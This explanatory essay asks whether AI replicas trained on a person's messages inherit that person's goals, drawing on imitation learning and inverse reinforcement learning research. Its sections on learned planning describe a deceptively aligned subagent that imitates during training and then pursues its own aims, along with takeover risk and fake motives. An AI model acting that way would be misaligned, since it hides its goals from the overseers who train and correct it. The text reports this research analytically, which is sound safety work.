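# Whether AI replicas trained to imitate a person inherit that person's motivations

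## What a personal replica is and what inheriting motivations would mean

A personal replica, also called an "AI clone", "digital twin" or "AI double", is an AI model that engineers build to speak and decide as one particular real person, the source person. They use a record of the person (messages, interviews, books, survey answers) and a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A good replica sounds like its source person, but it is harder to tell whether it also acquires that person's motivations, meaning the goals and values that explain a person's choices, including in new situations. People already rely on replicas without knowing the answer.

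According to The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and a corpus of internal communications, at first to get help with drafts. The bot captured his thinking and writing well enough that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now talk to the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring something to him.

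Suppose an employee asks the bot about a deal that would bring in money quickly but annoy a regulator. The bot will answer in Allaire's style. If it has also inherited his motivations, including how he weighs growth against a regulator's trust, the employee learns something about what he would decide. If it hasn't, the employee gets a general-purpose model's judgment in Allaire's voice and has no easy way of noticing.

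A single conversation rarely shows whether a replica has inherited a person's motivations. Lennybot, the double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, has about 100 conversations a day. When a reporter asked it how to launch a peanut brittle company for children, it objected that the real target was their parents. Rachitsky might well have said that, but so might any competent business chatbot. The question matters more when the person is no longer around to overrule the replica. Sensay, a start-up covered in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), plans to make AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a sort of consultant.

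Replicas differ from the more common assistants that adapt to a user's preferences. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a personalized agent, which is a tool customized for someone, from a personal agent, which replicates that person's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. An assistant can serve Allaire's goals without having any of his character. A replica is supposed to have his character, but it is unclear whether it also has his goals.

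### How engineers build a replica

A replica starts from an underlying model, a general language model that already has its own habits and has been trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text by many authors. In post-training, they turn it into a chat product with a helpful default persona, the Assistant, where a persona is a consistent character that a model's outputs express. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely the higher it scores on some reward.

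In 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed an influential account of what these stages do, called the Persona Selection Model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many humans, fictional characters and other agents, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which carries over whatever values those fragments contained. A replica therefore already has the Assistant's character when its training to imitate a person begins.

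Engineers can take two routes from here. The cheaper one leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) alone and puts information about the person into the model's input, which produces a prompted replica. This works because, according to the Persona Selection Model as *R²A* (2026) describes it, post-training and the context of the interaction jointly shape the persona that a model expresses. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one team that put two hours of interview transcripts in the input and another that used the raw text of a 500-question survey. When the record is too long for that, engineers add retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages relevant to the current question and inserts only those. Wellyanto and colleagues built their own replica this way, using ten years of one author's messages.

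Allaire's bot is probably a prompted replica too, although news reports say that he "trained" it. He built it with Anthropic's model, Claude. For Claude, a skill is a folder of instructions and other files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent loads the name and description of each skill at startup, and loads the rest into its context when a task seems to call for it. If the "Jeremy Allaire skill" is one of these, the bot runs on the same Claude that everyone else uses, with notes on Allaire added to its context.

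The other route is fine-tuning, which here means further training a model's weights on one person's outputs. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages, which came to 12,151 conversations and some 1.16 million training tokens (words or pieces of words) after cleaning. The researchers paired what others wrote with the volunteer's replies, then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two passes through the pairs. Retraining all the weights made the model substantially worse, so they used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer (*LoRA*, 2021). They also built versions that used retrieval, with and without fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning and retrieval copy different things about a person.

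### What the training rewards

An invented source person will help from here on. Ruth has run a regional food bank for fifteen years, and an engineer wants to fine-tune a model on her messages. This is imitation learning: training a model to predict and reproduce what a demonstrator did, without being told why. For a message of Ruth's, let *c* be the context, such as the email she was answering, and let *w*₁ to *w*ₜ stand for the words she wrote, in order, with *T* words in all. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible, summed over all her messages:

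$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to Ruth's actual next word or punctuation mark, given the context and her words so far. Suppose a sponsor asks to print a logo on the food parcels and Ruth's reply begins with "no". If the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds 1.61 to the total (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.8, the word adds 0.22.

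No term in the formula stands for a goal. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make the point about pretraining, which uses the same objective. The speakers in the training text had emotions, beliefs and goals, which they bundle into a variable *z*, but the data do not record *z*. They write the distribution of human replies *u* as a mixture:

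$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

In words, the chance of a given reply is an average over all possible speakers, each weighted by how well they fit the context. Training checks only the left-hand side, against the words people wrote. Two models that assign quite different probabilities to the speaker *z* get the same score if they predict the same words. This is one way that matching behaviour can come from different goals.

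A model could still pick up goals from such training. Speakers are fairly consistent, so a model can predict text better if it infers what sort of person is writing, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports the hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas for this reason. On this view, a model could acquire Ruth's goals for the same reason it acquires her punctuation, which is that both lower the loss. Her goals would probably lower it less, because punctuation appears in every message, while a goal makes a difference only where someone with other goals would have written something else. Fifteen years of messages arranging deliveries may include few such cases.

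### Four things a replica could copy

Ruth's style is the easiest to describe. She writes in lower case, skips greetings and signs off with "r". A replica that had only her style would answer any question in this clipped way, but the content of its answers would come from the underlying model.

She has also said many times that sponsors should keep their logos off food parcels. A replica that has copied her stated opinions will repeat this one when asked, perhaps with her reasons. To do so, it needs little more than access to the right old email. But that email doesn't specify what to do when a dairy offers a year of free refrigeration in return for putting its logo on the parcels.

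For that, it needs her value trade-offs, meaning how much of one good thing she will give up to get another. Suppose Ruth once accepted a logo in exchange for a refrigerated van, refused one for cash, and gave up a large grant because the funder wanted to see clients' identity papers. A replica that has learned these trade-offs would accept the dairy's offer and refuse another donor who asked for clients' names, although neither offer appears in the record.

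Then the county proposes to take over the whole operation. It will feed twice as many people, and Ruth's charity will close. Ruth should accept if she wants people to eat, but refuse if she wants an institution that answers only to its volunteers. For fifteen years, either aim would have led her to write the same emails, because a stronger charity fed more people. The county's proposal is a new situation, a case unlike those in the training record, where goals that fitted the record equally well can lead to different choices. A replica has copied her goal only if it makes the choice she would. If it can act as well as talk, the goal should also show in what it does next, such as drafting a handover plan or rallying the trustees.

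Most research on replicas measures the upper part of this list. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) splits fidelity to a person into six capabilities: opinion consistency, memory recall, logical reasoning, lexical fidelity, persona tone and syntactic style. It tested prompted models, which did best on vocabulary and opinions. Goals are not among the six, though they do appear in the part of the benchmark that uses characters from novels. There, the researchers wrote each character's goals and motivations into a profile as background, so a model that acts on them is following a description rather than inferring them from behaviour. High marks on such a benchmark are good evidence about style and opinions, but little evidence about cases like the county's offer.

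*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual framework for personality clones, shows how easy it is to confuse the levels. Brunet groups values, style and traits into a single component, "dispositions", and conjectures that it is easy to copy. That seems right for style, but Ruth's example suggests that values should be listed separately, since a few hundred messages can be enough to determine her style, while fifteen years of them don't establish what her goal is. Brunet concedes that goals don't fit cleanly into any of the framework's main components, and puts them in a separate register with resources and commitments.

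### When a replica counts as having a motivation

The most familiar standard is prediction, under which a replica has Ruth's motivation if it chooses as she would in new situations. Ruth herself may answer the same dilemma differently a month later, so the usual ceiling for judging a replica is her self-consistency, or how often she gives the same answer when asked again. Brunet would drop the single right answer and instead require a clone to match the distribution of responses that the person might have given. By that measure, a replica may answer differently from Ruth, provided she might have given that answer herself.

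Good prediction does not require a shared goal. Ruth's deputy may know exactly what she will say to the county and still think she is wrong. Predicting and wanting are closer together in a replica than in a deputy, because the replica's prediction is also its output. Once an engineer connects that output to an email account or a payment system, the replica approves a request by predicting that the person would say yes.

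A stricter standard requires the motivation to hold under pressure and over time, though behavior can still vary with the situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona by what persists across everything one speaker writes, and allows that someone may be formal at work and casual with friends so long as the values stay consistent. Ruth's replica may be curt with the dairy and warm with a volunteer, but it should not hand over clients' names because a donor's fourth email was angrier than the third. Its character also should not drift, meaning change gradually as it keeps running. Brunet observes that ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week are different tests of stability over time.

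When Ruth gives way to a donor, she lives with the result, but an operator can restore her replica to yesterday's saved copy. Brunet conjectures that an agent with information about this possibility, and whose behaviour depends on that information, will not durably show the caution and commitment of someone whose losses are permanent. Brunet presents the conjecture as something to test, and it assumes that a system cannot easily fake signs of caution and commitment over long periods.

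The strictest standard requires something inside the model to play the causal role of a goal, meaning that it steers choices across many kinds of request and that changing it changes those choices. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to read off what the model represents, cannot establish this alone, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Intervening on the activations provides better evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, at various points during pretraining and used them to steer the finished chat model. Even the early vectors changed how strongly the model expressed the trait. This shows that researchers can find internal features that causally affect a model's character, but a general trait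 is much less specific than a motivation such as one woman's wish to keep her charity independent.

The standard a replica should meet depends on its use. An employee who wants to know what Allaire would say about a proposal only needs the replica to predict the answer. A company that lets a replica negotiate unattended for months needs its motivation to last. Evidence about the internal causes of a replica's behaviour matters most when nobody can test the relevant cases in advance, because it gives a reason to expect good behaviour in those cases too.

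None of these standards depends on whether the replica is conscious, because motivation here means whatever explains and predicts choices. Brunet treats identity similarly, setting aside the problem of why physical processes give rise to experience and judging a clone by whether observers can tell it from the original. Brunet accepts that, under this approach, anyone who claims a hidden difference between two systems must explain how it would show in behaviour. Two replicas of Ruth, one with her goal and one with only her habits, meet this requirement because they would respond differently to the county's offer.

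## What a record of behaviour can reveal about goals

Fifteen years of Ruth's emails fit two different goals equally well, and fifteen more years of the same work would not show which one she has. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour has this problem, whether they read the emails themselves or train a model on them.

Martin, an invented financial adviser, has never lied to a client. He may value honesty for its own sake, or he may be honest only to protect his reputation or only to stay out of court. A typical lie would earn him €1,000 in extra commission. If the client found out, gossip would cost him €50,000 in lost business and a lawsuit would cost him €80,000. If *q* is the chance that the client finds out, an adviser who weighs only the commission and his reputation tells the truth when 50,000*q* is more than 1,000, that is, when *q* is above 2%. One who weighs only the commission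 and the lawsuit tells the truth when *q* is above 1.25%. An adviser who cares enough about honesty tells the truth whatever *q* is.

Clients read their statements and colleagues check the files, so the chance of a lie being discovered, *q*, was at least 10% in every case on record. All three advisers would have left the same record. The honest adviser would act differently from the other two only when nobody could discover the lie, for example when a dying client has no heirs and nobody will open the file again. Training on that record therefore cannot favour one of the three motives over the others, and a replica's answer to the dying client must depend on something else, such as the tendencies of the underlying model.

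Finding such a case in the record would help, but less than it seems, because Martin's choices depend both on what he wants and on how well he pursues it. If he did once tell a dying client the truth, he may have done it out of honesty. He may also care only about his reputation and have badly overestimated the chance that someone would discover a lie.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this problem a precise form. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and infers what they are trying to achieve. They describe a person with three objects. The policy π lists what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and higher numbers mean that the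 person wants it more. The planner *p* turns the reward into actions, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer in their set-up has the unrealistic advantage of knowing π completely, so they can already predict every action and would learn nothing from further watching. Even so, the observer cannot work out *R*, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner outputs the policy no matter what reward function it receives.

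Martin's honest behaviour fits three very different accounts. One uses a simple reward function that gives 1 to whatever he actually does and 0 to everything else, another uses the negative of that function, and the third uses no reward at all.

| Version of Martin | Reward for telling the truth | Reward for lying | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Tells the truth |
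| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Tells the truth |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores reward | Tells the truth |

The anti-rational Martin longs to lie and fails every time. That sounds absurd, and the obvious defence is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so no account can be much shorter than π itself. All three versions in the table need only π and a few extra lines of code, which puts them among the simplest accounts available. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its opposite, because flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward takes very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. (These results assume a reasonable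 programming language, since someone could always design one in which the right answer happens to be short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible account, which matches human judgement about what Martin wants and where he goes wrong, is more complex than the silly ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In anchoring, for instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number change how much people will pay for an item, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of one person would need all such details, and very little in the person's behaviour shows that these biases are mistakes.

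The three Martins act identically in every situation, so a replica with his complete policy would do what he does whichever account is true. Which account is true starts to matter when someone changes the planner. An engineer who gives the replica longer to think, or tells it to do what Martin would do if he made no mistakes, is trying to keep the reward and replace the planner. With a better planner, the rational Martin behaves as before, the anti-rational Martin starts lying, and the Martin with only habits has no goal to pursue. The damage could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and others which implies that, whatever an agent does without knowing the true reward function, its shortfall under some candidate reward function is at least half the worst possible.

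People still judge each other's goals and mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires shared "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions regret* gives the example of anchoring, which almost everyone regards as a bias rather than something people value. A language model has probably absorbed many such assumptions, because its training text is full of people explaining why other people did things. It would therefore tend to interpret Martin much as an average writer would. That is better than interpreting him as anti-rational, but an average writer may be wrong about whether he is honest or merely careful.

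Martin could also check the interpretation himself. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tested a similar approach, using a method that infers a profile of each participant's preferences. Predictions became more accurate when participants edited their profiles. The result concerns predicted choices, which are closer to motivation than style is, but it doesn't show that an edited profile stays accurate in unfamiliar cases. Armstrong and Mindermann are also wary of self-assessment because it is unstable. They cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite a survey in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

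### The case that imitation is safe

A replica that imitated Martin almost perfectly might have to share his goals. The most developed argument for something close to this comes from research on extinction risk. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, they conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe must explain very carefully how the training fails.

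Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper in an online forum, agreed with its conclusion but thought its argument was weak. Barnett argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there are no data on what a person would do with the opportunity. Vasco Grilo replied that people gain power gradually, that their desire for more power weakens as they get richer, and that a good imitator would share this disposition. Barnett did not think the disposition was so common, and would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the ability to get it and spend it. Barnett expects imitators to be safe mainly because they won't be very powerful, rather than because of what they want. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want most of humanity dead, and that a good imitator of such a person would be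 dangerous.

*Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), an earlier discussion, addressed how accurately an imitation would need to copy a person's values. Cohen had proposed recording a group of people at a keyboard, learning their joint policy, and running many fast copies of it. One commenter argued that a safe imitation would have to model human values accurately, whereas a dangerous AI would need only a rough idea of them. Cohen replied that small to moderate errors did not seem world-ending, because it would take an extreme error to model a human as wholly indifferent to human life.

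The argument from imitation, if it works, rules out goals that would have made the record look very different. That is a reasonable answer about extinction, but it gives little comfort to Martin's clients. A replica that lies to a dying client once in twenty years is still a good imitation by almost any measure, so the argument rules out neither honesty nor fear of gossip as the replica's motive.

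### Planning inside the imitator

Several objections that Cohen and Hutter answer depend on the possibility that a network trained to imitate someone might itself start planning towards the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses a bottle cap to explain the underlying idea. A human designer optimised the cap to hold water in, but the cap does not optimise anything. Training, however, could produce a neural network that runs its own search, predicting the outcomes of possible plans and picking those that lead to some result.

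David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, applied this to imitation in *Imitation learning considered unsafe* (2019). Human decisions come partly from planning, so a model that imitates them well should learn something like the planning process, though it probably won't learn it exactly. In Krueger's example, a human plans over a limited period, and the model learns to plan the same way but without the limit. If Martin plans only as far as his retirement, a replica with his ambitions but no time limit might sacrifice any number of present clients to improve the firm's position a century from now.

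Cohen and Hutter answer that the record rules this out. An unlimited planner would have behaved differently from Martin in ordinary cases too, and it is needlessly complicated to model him as a normal human in most contexts and a perfect optimiser in a few special ones. Cohen had made the point to Krueger in 2019, arguing that a person who pursued any possible goal with superhuman planning would be expected to take dramatic actions. The actual person never took them, so an ideal learner discards the hypothesis at once.

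Krueger thought this a very good argument, but replied that real networks learn in jumps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits and quirks of human planning, and the period in between would be dangerous. Personal replicas make this worry more concrete, because their underlying model can already plan before it is trained on any of Martin's words, and it then has to learn all his limits from his record. Another participant in the discussion of Krueger's post suggested, as a safeguard, training a second model to tell the imitator's actions from the human's and giving it access to the imitator's internal states so that it can detect subtle plans. Krueger doubted that anyone would achieve indistinguishable imitation in time for this to be practical.

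Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2008 that predicting accurately requires deciding what to pay attention to, and that these decisions serve the goal of accuracy. More computers and more control over the world would help achieve almost any goal, including this one. Cohen and Hutter respond that the part of the network directing attention has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model that covers only its effects within that computation fits everything that has happened so far. Adding effects on the planet would make the model more complex without improving the fit, so they expect learning to produce the narrower model.

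Yudkowsky later objected, in 2023, that a system that can simulate a human planning how to reach a goal must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but deny that this ability will act on its own. A planning routine takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their consequences, and returns a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails has no effect until something sends the emails. This reply is only partly reassuring if the replica has its own email account, though if the imitation is good, the plan will be the kind that Martin would make.

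The objection most relevant to motivation adapts the argument about deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Suppose a network contains a subagent, a goal-directed part with aims of its own, which imitates Martin during training so that training doesn't change its aims, and pursues them afterwards. Its record of imitation would be flawless. Cohen and Hutter point out that the subagent's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that simulates Martin. A component that always outputs "yes" could do the same job, so training should gradually remove the subagent. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that some network architectures complicate it. They also note that the original paper drew its examples from reinforcement learning, where training rewards success rather than resemblance.

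These replies rely heavily on simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is no guide to a person's goals. The two positions are compatible because simplicity can count against a goal that requires extra machinery or would have produced different behaviour, but it cannot be used to choose between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Most of Cohen and Hutter's targets are of the first kind.

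### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and Hutter themselves identified a limit to what an imitator can learn about new situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analysed an ideal imitator that keeps every computable hypothesis about a person and gives more weight to simpler ones. Let ν be a good hypothesis about Martin. Now construct another, ν′, that makes the same predictions as ν until some event *E* that has never happened, and after that predicts completely different behaviour. Both have predicted every recorded action equally well, so the record cannot change their relative weight *w*. All that counts against ν′ is its extra length:

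$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} \geq 2^{-\Delta}$$

Here Δ is an upper bound on the number of extra bits needed to specify the event and the new behaviour. If Δ were 10, ν′ would keep at least about a thousandth of the weight of ν. More data helps a little, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated to describe as the record grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

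For a replica that only imitates, a thousandth would often be negligible. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with what happens when developers then apply reinforcement learning, which can find and amplify behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out. Their theorem describes an ideal learner that nobody can build, but it shows that even perfect reasoning from a record cannot fully rule out a Martin who behaves differently once the situation is new enough.

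One proposal is to replace the ideal imitator with the one described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which can ask the person for help. This imitator keeps every hypothesis whose weight is above a threshold. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and hands the decision to the person with the remaining probability.

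In an ordinary meeting, the honest and reputational hypotheses about Martin might both give a probability of 0.98 to telling the truth and 0.02 to lying. These add up to 1, so the imitator acts alone. With the dying client, the honest hypothesis might give the same probabilities, while the reputational one gives 0.10 to the truth and 0.90 to the lie. The lower values for truth and lying are now 0.10 and 0.02, so the imitator asks Martin with the remaining probability of 0.88. It therefore asks mainly when the possible motivations predict different actions. The exact method takes too much computation to run. It also needs a source person who can still answer, which rules out a replica of someone who has left the company or died.

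### Predicting a person and being like one

The goal discussed so far is the one that best explains the imitated behaviour. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) suggests that a model could reproduce that behaviour in a very different way, because predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than being that person. Someone making up nonsense words can say "mongo" without effort, but it would be much harder to work out, from their previous three words and everything they had ever posted, that "mongo" had a 20% chance of coming next.

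Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to predict which mistakes he will make. When she plays him, she makes those mistakes on purpose, without becoming more error-prone herself. The same could be true of motives. An actress playing Martin would act worried about what the neighbours might hear without caring herself, and as long as she played him accurately, nobody could tell from a transcript that she didn't care.

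Commenters on the same post objected that human brains also spend much of their effort predicting sensory input, so the contrast with "being an actual human" is unclear. Yudkowsky answered that the post was only a reply to people who thought that training on human text could never produce abilities beyond those of the humans who wrote it. Another commenter complained that the post's argument is about the training task, while its title is about what the trained model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that humans are also predictors at one level of description, and that at levels where humans are something more, so is an AI.

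The narrower claim is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the replica shares Martin's motives. Training a network to predict Martin could produce an actress, which plays him without sharing his motives. It could also produce a network organised much as he is, in which a concern for honesty guides behaviour as it does in him. To distinguish the two, researchers have to look inside the model or find cases where the imitation fails.

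### Uploading by imitation

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) begins with a thought experiment in which someone scans a person's brain and runs the copy on a computer. Wyeth expects that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and that for some people the match in goals could be nearly perfect. Since the copy could run faster than the original, a more capable system would then share a less capable one's goals. Nobody can make such a scan, so Wyeth proposes that a program gradually learn to model the person, from behaviour and from whatever science can add about the brain, until it amounts to a copy.

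Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's argument about the actress. A simulation of Ruth needs to produce only one reply, but a predictor has to give sensible probabilities to all the replies she might have written, and this extra work might favour some cleverer process over a plain simulation. The extra work disappears if the input fully determines her next action. Wyeth would therefore give the model a great deal of information about Ruth's state at each moment, including recordings of her brain. If the recordings were too recent, the model could read off a decision she had already made, so Wyeth would supply older and older recordings as training went on.

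The biggest obstacle to the plan, according to a note Wyeth added at the top of the post, is that the information supplied to the model must screen off the rest of the world. This means that once the model has that information, no other fact about the world would improve its prediction. Suppose Ruth emails a supplier because of a phone call that isn't in the record. A model can predict her email better if it can guess what the caller said, so training rewards knowledge of callers, suppliers and the price of milk. The result could be a powerful model of the world in which Ruth is only one part. Wyeth thinks avoiding this would take a very carefully constructed learning environment, and isn't sure how difficult that would be. In 2019, a commenter on Krueger's post had raised the related difficulty that a decision may depend on what someone had for lunch, which makes it hard to say where the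 person ends and the environment begins.

Existing personal replicas are a long way from this. The message archive that Guo and colleagues used records one side of a person's life and leaves out most of what caused their behaviour, and the replica started from a pretrained model. Wyeth urges people to train from scratch instead of fine-tuning a large pretrained model, so that the system doesn't begin much smarter than the person if the other precautions fail. One commenter reported surprisingly good results from "sideloading", which approximates a person with a very long prompt. Wyeth replied that fine-tuning a general model is unlikely to produce a copy that behaves properly in new situations, and that prompting is worse.

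One reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could make a network generalise reliably outside its training data, a notorious problem in machine learning that affects far simpler tasks than copying a person. Wyeth thinks the problem is tractable. Another reader suggested letting an AI build a model of the whole world first and then extracting the person from it. This would use everything the AI had learned about psychology and physics, and could keep up with changes in the person, but someone would have to find the person among the model's internal representations. Wyeth considers this approach harder than pure imitation.

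Other objections assumed that the copying would work. One commenter described a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive, and argued that copying such a person faithfully would make the replica dangerous. Wyeth proposed copying many people and having the copies restrain each other, as people do now. Another commenter asked what a copy should do when its original's preferences are too vague to guide it. Wyeth replied that someone's values may be about as complex as their mind, in which case finding out what they value would more or less require running the mind. If so, Ruth has no short list of goals for a replica to inherit, and a replica would have to copy a great deal of her to acquire her motivation.

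### Adding brain recordings

Wyeth's use of brain data has a precedent in *WBE and DRL* (whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning), an essay in which Gwern Branwen credits the idea to a commentator called starspawn0. Gwern describes a middle way between scanning an entire brain and training a network without any brain data. Researchers would record people's brain activity or eye movements while they look at pictures or listen to music, and use the recordings as extra training data. For example, a network learning to drive could also learn to predict where human drivers look, which would teach it what matters in a scene.

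In one version of the training that Gwern sketches, researchers show the same images to many people and record their brains. They then adjust a shared network slightly so that its internal activity is closer to one person's recordings, and repeat this with the next person. Gwern explicitly aims to capture what human brains have in common, not to copy any particular brain. Such a network might still be a better starting point for a personal replica, because Gwern expects that with enough data from enough people, a model could adapt quickly to someone new. Most of the studies listed in the essay deal with tasks such as classifying images and music, and none of them tests whether a network acquired anybody's goals.

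Brain recordings have one clear advantage over emails as evidence of motivation, because they capture more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who sees only behaviour, and the three Martins who behave alike would have different thoughts. A Martin with nothing but habits would reject a lie without weighing it up, while one who cared only about his reputation might consider each time who could find out. Recordings might pick up some of these differences. Gwern also suggests using brain responses as a training signal for things that people find hard to put into words, such as moral judgements and feelings of safety.

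A recording of brain activity does not by itself show what the signals mean. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose entire program is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The machine could value the first button and malfunction when the switch is pressed, or it could value the second and be repaired by the switch, or the switch could signal which button is worth pressing now. The program is the same in each case, so knowing it does not settle what the machine values. A brain is far more complicated, and researchers learn what its signals mean largely by comparing them with what people do and report, so some of the ambiguity in behaviour carries over to the interpretation of the signals.

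Recordings also cover only the situations in which they were made. If Martin wore a headset through a thousand ordinary meetings, the data might show that he often thinks about his reputation. That would be evidence about him, but it would not show whether he would still tell a client the truth if nobody would ever check the file, because he may not know that himself until it happens.

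## Whether training on one person's words captures style, opinions or values

Most researchers who build replicas from a person's own words have tested them by asking people who know that person whether the replica sounds right. This gives good evidence about style and some about opinions. Researchers rarely run the harder test of how a replica acts when nobody will check its work, such as when it handles the file of a client with no heirs. Only a few studies come close to testing values, and their results are less encouraging.

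### What friends recognise

Guo and colleagues, who used ten years of one volunteer's messages, put the same 60 questions to the volunteer and several replicas. Half the questions were small talk, such as what news the volunteer had seen lately, and half asked for opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years then ranked the shuffled answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's own.

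In head-to-head comparisons, the fine-tuned model beat an unmodified model with retrieval 60.8% of the time. A model with both fine-tuning and retrieval beat retrieval alone 69.4% of the time and fine-tuning alone 61.4%. The friends still ranked the volunteer's own answers first more often than any replica's. But five strangers, who had only a summary of the volunteer's education, work and demographics, significantly preferred one replica, which had no fine-tuning, to the real person. A new employee at Circle who consults the Allaire bot is probably more like these strangers than like the friends.

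Fine-tuning helped mainly with small talk, where brevity and informal phrasing matter, while retrieval helped more with opinions. Asked whether they preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with fine-tuning alone replied that it was a tough one and that both had their appeal, which is how an Assistant tends to answer, but in a more casual voice. Both models that combined fine-tuning with retrieval of stored messages answered big cities.

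The study had one volunteer and a small panel of friends, who judged wording and content together, so a wrong opinion in the right voice could still rank highly. The opinion questions also covered preferences that may well have come up in ten years of messages, in which case a good answer requires little more than finding the right message. Using more message history improved the match with the volunteer's answers up to about eight years, after which the match got slightly worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that older messages may be out of date, which leaves it unclear which version of a person a replica should copy.

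*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested replicas of 12 people in live conversation, using 114 participants who knew those people. Each participant chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a replica, then guessed which it was and rated how human it seemed from 1 to 7. Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

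| Who was replying | Judged to be the real person | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted replica, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Fine-tuned on the full record, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned on the full record, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

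Participants recognised the real person only about 71% of the time, so that is the baseline for the replicas. Replicas fine-tuned from an eight-billion-parameter model did far better than prompted replicas built on much larger models. But the prompted replicas ran on 2024 models, whose polished, overenthusiastic replies gave them away, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

The memory system, which supplied summaries of the person's past conversations, raised the pass rate by only two percentage points, well within the margin of error. It made the replica more convincing on personal topics, but ratings on general topics fell slightly, partly because the replica sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a replica gets its style from fine-tuning and its facts from stored text.

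The fine-tuned replicas also sometimes changed the subject or their opinion mid-chat. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people in real conversations often respond to outside events that the model has no record of. Whatever the cause, a replica that drops an opinion within three minutes may have learned how the person expresses opinions without learning that opinion.

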